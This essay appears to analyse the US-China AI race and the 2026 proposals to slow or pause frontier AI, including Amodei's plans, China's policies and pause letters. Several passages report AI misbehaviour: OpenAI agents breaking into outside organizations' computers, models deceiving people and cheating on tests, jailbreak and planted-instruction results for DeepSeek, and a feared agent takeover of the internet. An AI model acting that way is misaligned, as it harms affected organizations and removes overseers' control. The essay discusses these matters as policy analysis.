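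Estimates based on compute fall within Anthropic's range. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, which means it grows tenfold in about 17 months. The measured lag is less than half as long, presumably because Chinese companies copy, rent chips abroad and use their own chips efficiently. Preventing the copying and renting might bring the lag closer to 17 months, though China would still have its efficient methods and whatever American companies publish.

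Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor the United States could control. China has no comparable way to slow American AI, though it could halt much of the world's chip production by attacking or blockading Taiwan. Withholding magnets would hurt American carmakers far more than AI companies. If China took the lead, the United States would therefore have a better chance of regaining it than China has had of taking it. That chance would be much smaller if China took the lead during a rapid acceleration and used it to attack American computer systems.

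### A lead as time for safety

Many people who fear losing control of AI also want the United States to stay ahead, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thought the United States might need to pause development for six months during the most dangerous period to make sure that the systems were safe. He argued that it could use part of a two-year lead to do this, but that a two-month lead would leave no margin, and it would probably rush ahead for fear that China would overtake it.

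Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to pass safety laws that might slow their own side. Opponents of American safety laws had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and Amodei conceded in an interview with ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct".

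Chinese companies have also done less to make their models safe. By Anthropic's count, only three of the 13 leading companies had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had reported testing whether its models could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence of whether a company could keep control of a much more capable system, which no company in either country has had to do.

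In this version of the argument, a lead gives the United States time to slow down without falling behind. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Unless China slows down too, delaying those levels by a year would shorten the American lead by a year, whether companies stop completely or work more slowly for longer. A lead of four to eight months is too short for that. The plan therefore requires either a larger lead or Chinese cooperation, and Amodei proposes to seek both, through export controls and talks with Beijing. A delay could shorten the lead by less if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models.

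A further difficulty is that the US companies ahead of China are also racing each other. OpenAI's closest rivals are Anthropic and Google, so a seven-month lead over China doesn't give OpenAI seven months to spare. The events of 29 September 2026, described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), illustrate this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards but relies on the companies to police themselves. On the same day, OpenAI launched products meant to act more independently, and the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' computers.

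The lead over China did not make OpenAI cautious, and a bigger one might not either. Somebody would have to make all the American companies slow down together. Amodei accepts this and wants government support, because some of the coordination he has in mind is legally difficult for competitors. His November essay calls for legislation that would include speed limits on AI research done by AI. The accord refers only vaguely to possible future "laws or regulations". Without such rules, American companies would probably use up a larger lead competing with each other, and the safety argument for having one would be much weaker.

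### A lead in what?

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in, by how much, or what it could then do. Different countries may lead in language models, hacking, robots, weapons and the everyday use of AI. He would judge any advantage by whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the other side has a defence against it, and whether it would last beyond the next model release. An ability to break into American weapons systems in a way that Americans could neither detect nor repair would pass this test, but first place on a chatbot ranking would not.

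Anthropic can answer the objection in the case of hacking. If a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, Beijing could have had months to exploit the security flaws it found. Defenders could have patched those flaws afterwards, but they couldn't have recovered the stolen data. The case is weaker for Amodei's other example, that China would be able to dominate democracies militarily with AI-driven drones. China already makes most of the world's small drones and their parts. Better models would make the drones more dangerous, but an American lead in models would do little to make up for the country's shortage of drone factories.

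Other critics, such as McDonald and Burrows in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that the ability to use AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model, much as Ding argues about earlier technologies. Chinese officials seem to hold a similar view, since they aim mainly to spread AI through industry and public services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch, by contrast, predicted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century".

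The disagreement is largely about how fast AI will improve. If it improves gradually, adoption will probably matter more than a lead in capability. If progress accelerates rapidly, a year-old model might be so much weaker than the newest one that wide adoption couldn't make up for it. Anthropic also replies that better models attract more users, so a lead in capability helps adoption. This is true up to a point, but many businesses already choose cheaper Chinese models that they find good enough.

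### Does talk of a race create one?

Some people who study the competition dislike the word "race". On the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Kyle Chan said that it "oversimplifies the dynamic". David Edelman thought that China had a real political and economic drive to compete, but that Americans used the idea of a race more to justify policies after the fact.

Companies have an obvious interest in the idea that the United States must stay ahead. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes years of similar lobbying. A company that persuades officials it is defending the country can hope for contracts, cheap electricity and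 lighter regulation. This is a good reason to check its claims, though they may still be true.

A more serious worry is what political scientists call the security dilemma. One country takes steps it considers defensive, a second sees them as threatening and responds, and the first then feels its fears were justified. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of ignoring this dilemma and making conflict with China more likely. The dispute over chips and rare earths has followed the pattern fairly closely, with each government describing its restrictions as a response to the other's.

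Those who want the United States to stay ahead can reply that China announced in 2017, five years before the chip controls, that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Milder American language alone would hardly have changed that goal. But American policy probably affects how quickly and secretly Chinese officials pursue it, and how much they care about safety.

The danger would be greatest if the United States seemed about to gain a permanent lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It might do so once it existed, but until then, Chinese leaders who believed that a lost lead could never be recovered would have a strong reason to act.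 American officials who repeat that claim to build support at home should expect Beijing to take it seriously too.

### Who would control the winning system

The argument assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, would not serve American interests just because an American company trained it. Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, in which Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when discussing China.

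Both dangers could be real, and Amodei wants to slow down because of the first, so the contradiction is less sharp than it looks. But he also writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". That is hard to reconcile with his own account of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies and similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies publish more about such failures and have the most capable models, so their worse public record doesn't prove that they are less careful than Chinese companies. Still, the incidents show that an American lead doesn't guarantee control. If American companies had to take much greater risks to stay ahead, the country could keep its lead and still lose control of the AI it developed.

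If the system does obey, its owner might abuse it, and the best-known arguments for American leadership give reasons to worry about this. Anthropic points out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagined robot soldiers and police that obey a single leader, with no risk of a coup or a revolt. He wrote that anyone would struggle to resist the temptation to use such power, and hoped that the American constitutional tradition would be strong enough.

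Unlike China's leaders, an American president has to face elections, courts and a free press. That is a strong reason to prefer American leadership, especially given China's use of facial recognition and mass surveillance against the people of Xinjiang. But those restraints also depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order, and AI could replace many of them in a democracy too. The third premise is therefore strongest if the United States legally limits who may command such systems, and for what purposes, before the systems become powerful enough to make the law hard to enforce.

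## What China's government and AI companies want from AI

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and public offices, and running it on Chinese chips and software. Several leading Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. Officials let them try but haven't organized the country around the attempt. Americans who argue for staying ahead usually assume instead that China is trying to build superintelligence first.

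If China's government expected superintelligence to decide its competition with the United States, it would see an American pause as its chance to win. A pause would be less useful to a government that mainly wanted to spread existing AI, and such a government would also lose less from a limit on its own largest training runs.

A government racing to superintelligence would probably set goals for what its best models could do, buy every good chip it could get, concentrate them in a few huge data centres and keep its strongest models secret. A government that cared more about adoption would set targets for how widely AI is used, spread its money over many companies and encourage them to publish their models. Public documents can't rule out a secret project, so Beijing's treatment of scarce chips is better evidence than its published plans.

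### Plans and money

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), told ministries and provinces in its AI Plus plan to bring AI into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set targets for how widely people should use AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030, and it wants a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035. The plan gives specific instructions for crop breeding, care for the elderly and bids for public contracts, and encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work. The cabinet promised more public money, long-term state investment and government purchases, but named no sum. It also asked for better AI chips and very large computing clusters, which a country would need to train frontier models but also to serve hundreds of millions of users.

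A companion policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, covers manufacturing. Officials want factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models and plan to select 1,000 companies as examples for other companies, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026–2030 in March 2026. AI appears in it 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments from a Stanford University project. The numerical targets are again economic. According to China Briefing, the core digital industries are meant to grow from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5% by 2030, and research spending across the economy is meant to rise by more than 7% a year.

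China's 15th Five-Year Plan has one modest line on AGI, which encourages the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan reads the line more cautiously. She told DigiChina that the Chinese term stresses how many uses a system has, whereas American definitions stress human-like intelligence. She takes AGI's absence from the government's 2026 annual work report as a sign that leaders see it as a longer-term goal. The plan also calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. But the plan lists that project under brain science, next to the treatment of brain diseases, and its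 section on AI research calls for chips, basic software and ways to interpret what models do.

Much of the money reaches companies indirectly. The finance ministry has proposed that officials comparing bids treat domestic products as if they cost 20% less. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan, roughly $500 billion, by the end of 2025, though AI companies received only part of that. Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, calls the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics", so nobody can calculate a total AI budget from these measures.

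The incentives also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips that are worse for training. Beijing kept out the 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has about the same peak computing speed as an H100, so China turned away roughly two-thirds as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year. This is the best single piece of evidence that Beijing cares more about self-reliance than about reaching AGI in the next year or two, because a government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would want its best researchers to have the best chips available.

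China's existing chips are also scattered. Local governments built many data centres to meet their own targets, often without enough customers. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium cites a state-backed estimate that only about 28% of Chinese organizations' computing goes through cloud services, compared with 60% in the United States. The new plan would pool this capacity in a national network. Whatever the plan's current purpose, the network would make a concentrated training effort easier later.

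China may also emphasize AI adoption and efficiency out of necessity. With a tenth of the American compute, it can't easily put more compute into training than the United States does, even if its leaders would prefer to be first. Its priorities would be clearer if Chinese factories could make plenty of good chips. Officials could then use them mainly to serve customers, or give a few companies enough to overtake the best American models.

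China's government also has military and security aims for AI. The five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes, and in AI Plus the cabinet wants AI to help with policing and national security. The five-year plan also refers to "fierce international competition" and winning the "strategic initiative", language that Chorzempa finds strikingly similar to that of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The government is competing with the United States over AI, but it isn't relying on a single invention to win.

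### What the companies say and spend

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu went further in September 2025, calling AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Moonshot and Z.ai also describe AGI as their aim, and ByteDance has run a long-term AGI research programme, Seed Edge, since January 2025. Ambitious statements help Chinese companies attract investors and researchers, as they do in the US. But these companies also train models close to the frontier, which is expensive and unnecessary if they only want to supply cheap assistants to factories.

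Some of their staff feel caught in a race. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level programs for AI chips at DeepSeek, predicted on his blog that AI would match him at this work within six months to a year. He saw no point in holding back, because other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, as translated in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Employees of American AI companies give much the same reason for wanting a slowdown that covers everyone. If Liu is right about his own job, Chinese companies are also approaching the point where AI does much of the work of improving AI.

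China's AI companies spend far less than their American rivals. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages about $18 billion a year, a fifth of what Google's parent company spent on capital projects in 2025. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026. China's AI startups are much smaller. OpenAI spent some $5 billion on research compute in 2024, nearly 50 times Z.ai's revenue in 2025.

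Low spending doesn't show that the companies lack ambition, because they can't buy all the chips they want. According to Anthropic, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of access to restricted American chips as "huge, really huge", and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Beijing evidently disagrees, and by holding back the H200s it deprived its own AI companies of compute they needed.

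China's government and its AI companies want different things, and Americans deciding whether to pause AI development would have to consider both. Chinese companies might overtake American ones during a pause even if Beijing didn't order them to. If they did, Chinese officials who had shown little interest in AGI would have a lead in it to protect.

### Safety rules and practice

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety from accidents and security against attackers, as CSET's translators note. An official who asks for more AI *anquan* may mean protection against hackers, forbidden political content, or a system that escapes human control.

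Most of the binding rules concern what AI tells the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models should refuse at least 95% of the questions they ought to refuse. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a separate law on labelling AI-generated content followed in 2025.

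These rules restrict companies, since an unregistered chatbot can't legally serve the Chinese public. But the 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. Registration therefore wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model, and officials wouldn't learn through registration that it was using one privately to speed up its research. A rule meant to enforce a pause would have to apply much earlier, when companies train their models.

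China relies on voluntary frameworks for the most serious AI risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published one with warning thresholds for risks including hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. A national framework published that September also covers loss of control. Neither framework requires a company to stop training a model that crosses a threshold.

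China generally waits to regulate new technology, an approach the five-year plan calls "trigger-based regulation". Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told DigiChina that officials let companies go ahead and step in quickly once a concrete problem appears. This works for problems that start small, such as misleading advertisements, but is badly suited to an AI that could cause a catastrophe the first time it went wrong. However, Zhang points out that China's hierarchical system can align laws, permits and local experiments quickly once leaders decide that something matters. If Beijing did decide to slow AI development, it could probably make Chinese companies obey sooner than Washington could make American ones.

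Chinese companies' safety practices are weaker than the frameworks. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety results, according to Anthropic, a competitor, though others may have run tests without publishing them. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. This finding covers only one company's models, which are now more than a year old.

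According to Anthropic, an independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. Refusals give little protection once a company has published a model's weights, because users can train them away. Safety then depends mainly on whether the company checks for dangerous abilities before publishing and holds the model back if it finds them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has strong hacking skills, only weeks after launching it, whereas Anthropic had first limited Mythos Preview to selected partners for about two months.

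Anthropic accepts that a growing number of Chinese researchers and policy specialists worry about these risks. So far, their concern has affected their own writing more than the companies' releases.

### Reactions to the American slowdown debate

On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei published his essay, China's commerce ministry answered American accusations that Chinese firms had distilled American models. A spokesperson called distillation a normal technical practice, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese firms, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions".

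On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and he asked all parties to work together. The head of the Ministry of State Security had earlier called in an article for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

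The sharper charge, that Amodei had written a "Cold War playbook", came from an editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist state tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper. The editorial said Amodei's real purpose was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). It added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so even this editorial treated the risk as serious enough to use as an argument.

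The Global Times then quoted Chinese experts who saw the same motive in both American camps. House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected a moratorium because China would catch up, while Amodei wanted to slow down and tighten controls on China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, concluded that officials wanted to preserve American dominance and companies wanted to hold back competitors. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Ma was right that nearly every prominent figure on both sides of the American debate wanted China to stay behind, but he overstated it when he said they all wanted to keep running, since OpenAI had paused its own training in July.

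The newspaper also chose which academics and researchers to quote, but their points were more specific. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that companies gain political importance and higher valuations by describing AI as decisive for national security. He also warned that the long-term risks deserved serious attention. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, thought Amodei contradicted himself by asking in the essay for both China's cooperation and measures to "widen America's lead", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

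Liu Shengyu at DeepSeek, who did not have to comment, made the strongest statement. He posted that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Irene Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that readers overwhelmingly supported Liu and that prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek did not endorse the post or ask him to remove it. Online comments are a poor sample of opinion, but Zhang also describes a wider change that is worrying for anyone who hopes for cooperation. Chinese engineers used to think that they and their American colleagues were working on the same project, but many now believe that the Americans are motivated by hostility to China.

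Xi was more conciliatory at the White House on 24 September, urging that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted new limits, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, by China's official account, Xi also proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The summit produced a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News reported, but this is better evidence of Trump's preferred wording than of a Chinese programme to build superintelligence.

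Xi's appeal followed an established Chinese position. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already called for AI to stay under human control. According to USSC, a research centre at the University of Sydney, China launched a Global AI Governance Action Plan at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation. Under AI Plus, China supports the United Nations as the main place to negotiate rules and promises to help poorer countries acquire AI. These proposals would give China more influence over the rules and more foreign users for its models, but they would not limit how capable a model may become.

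Neither Xi nor his ministries offered to slow Chinese AI development in any of these September statements. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an analyst outside China's state institutions, saw a difficulty for Beijing. If Washington wants help with frontier AI safety while denying China the chips to build frontier AI, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

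## What the calls for a pause have asked for

The first proposals for halting AI development, including the open letter of March 2023 and the "Statement on Superintelligence" of October 2025, did not mention China. By December 2026 Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, would accept a full pause only if China verifiably joined. Outside academics and campaigners led the early efforts, while staff and chief executives of AI companies led those of 2026, and most of them asked for something milder than a pause.

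### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the first pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. If the labs didn't act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

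No major company paused. Musk announced his own AI company that July, and by the following spring both Google and Anthropic had models to rival GPT-4. The letter probably had more effect on public debate. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, which China attended, though governments might have taken up the subject anyway because of ChatGPT's success.

The same institute organized the 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence that would last until there is scientific and public agreement to lift it, instead of for a fixed period. It is also narrower, since companies could keep improving AI short of superintelligence. The signatories ranged from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Such a ban is hard to apply because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, whereas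 the 2023 letter set its limit at an existing model.

### How the companies came round

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their successors, and said that slowing this development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. Anthropic argued that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. A pause by one lab, it said, "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Goldstein pointed out in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the word "China" never appears in the company's analysis.

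At the time, Amodei was asking for more conventional regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly them. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Companies could still have trained new models as fast as they liked.

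The employees' letter followed on 28 July, with 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,300 later. The signatories asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

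Within seven weeks, this request for tools had become a call to slow down. AI-assisted research had sped up progress over the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside organizations in July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mok cites a count of 172 million views for his post.

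Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Mok objects that such percentages are subjective, and nobody has a method for checking them. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

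### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly without stopping, and wrote that progress under this plan "will still seem fast". He thought a halt would deprive people of cures and economic growth, or leave AI to authoritarian governments. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

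The plan starts with embedded evaluators. Experts from an outside organization such as METR would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. They would see how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Parekh (2026) explains in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove confidential details, but the evaluators could say publicly if a removal mattered. Amodei put this step first because nobody can rely on a company's promise to slow down unless someone independent can check it. Anthropic committed to it alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have legal authority.

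Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to mediate and grant a waiver. He also wanted regulation to cover every American frontier lab, so that none lost business by being careful.

Amodei preferred to set the limits through "checkpoints" based on what a model can do. A model able to break out of the usual sandboxes (the sealed environments in which companies test AI) would need certified alignment before release. He considered limits on training compute, or on the use of AI in research, easier to get around. Another advantage of a checkpoint is that it delays a company only once its model has become dangerous, and only until the company can show that the model is safe. But it requires a reliable test of alignment, which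 doesn't exist yet. A checkpoint before release also doesn't cover a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to speed up its own research.

The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei thought some agreements were feasible, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, but he considered a full pause unlikely any time soon.

The same plan includes tighter controls on China, because democracies could slow down only as far as the American lead allowed. Bauschard reports that Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". To lengthen the American lead, Amodei wanted to deny China all advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access to chips, distillation and the theft of model weights.

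Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed 90 minutes later, and that Saturday evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that it pointed towards "the right path forward", though the details still needed work. None of the three said how much his company would slow down. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs took nine hours to come out in favour of a slower pace. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

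### Speed limits and the condition about China

In a second, more specific essay on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. States could pass stricter laws, and companies could still be sued for harm they caused even if they obeyed the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei backed three bills to tighten chip controls. Congress had passed little on AI, but Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought they could push a bill through despite a cool response from the White House.

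Anthropic first set some limits on itself. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Amodei called this six-week delay "very substantial", and over 100 staff are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

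These are small delays. If a company produces a new generation of models every four months and each generation depends on the last, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 11% and slows progress by roughly a tenth, or less if researchers can do other useful work in the meantime. Six weeks is between a sixth and a third of the American lead over China, which is four to eight months. But if Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google keep going, the national lead hardly shrinks, and Anthropic risks only its own position among American companies.

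On 6 December Amodei wrote that the United States should join a full pause only if it was global and included China. He rated the chances of that as "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as requiring a "truly global, verifiable pause".

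A week earlier, he had called pausing both undesirable and infeasible. A verified pause that covered China would remove only one of his reasons, the fear that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. People would still have to wait for the benefits, and he would still have his argument that companies can build AI safely without stopping. Perhaps he now values the extra time more, or perhaps he finds it easy to support the offer because he doesn't expect Beijing to accept it. He thinks a more realistic outcome is a global slowdown in which democracies slow down and use export controls to hold China back, while China's leaders limit their own AI because it threatens the Communist Party's power.

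### A lawsuit, and how the proposals compare

Some campaigners, unwilling to wait for Congress or Beijing, have asked a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

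| Proposal | Who would stop or slow down | What would stop or slow down | How long, and what would end it | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | Training of anything stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Not mentioned |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not mentioned |
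| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; governments would prepare the means | No period given | Part of an "international effort", if it joins |
| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Companies in democracies, then others if possible | Release of dangerous models, and AI research done by AI | Until evaluators confirm safety, within the limits of the American lead | Talks, along with tighter chip controls |
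| Amodei's post, December 2026 | All countries | Frontier development | No period given; he hopes to gain at least a year or two | Must verifiably take part |
| Public Citizen lawsuit, November 2026 | Five American companies | Development of the most advanced models | As long as the court ordered | Beyond the court's reach |

Of these proposals, only the lawsuit and the proposed moratorium on American data centres would stop American companies whatever China did. The usual objection, that China would overtake the United States, is therefore strongest against these two. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, which limits the slowdown to the size of the lead. It applies to a verified joint pause only if China refused to join or cheated.

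### The case for slowing down

Advocates of slowing down argue mainly that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them. Anthropic says its typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years before, because AI wrote most of it. AI can speed up safety research too, but Hubinger's admission suggests it hasn't done so enough. Goldstein reports that Anthropic fears models that help build the next generation could pass on their occasional misalignment in a worse form, until failures are common, nobody can explain them and people lose control.

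Suppose companies would build a dangerous system in two years, but safety researchers need three years to learn how to control it. If the companies slowed to two-thirds of their speed, the system would arrive after three years, just as the researchers were ready. The companies would not have to stop, and researchers could keep studying newer models, whereas a complete halt would leave them with only the existing ones. In both cases the delay helps only if safety research doesn't slow down too, which is why Amodei stresses using the time well.

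He admits that the extra time would have been of little use in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or hacking, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive people and cheat on tests, and researchers can watch them do it, look for the cause and test remedies. He calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His case assumes that the lessons will carry over to much more capable systems. That seems more plausible now than it did in 2023, because current models already work as agents, as more powerful ones would.

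OpenAI's incident in July is his main example. It did little damage, but he fears that within 6–12 months (March to September 2027), a similar group of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them together. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Parekh, who is sceptical of the call to slow down, notes that this forecast can at least be tested.

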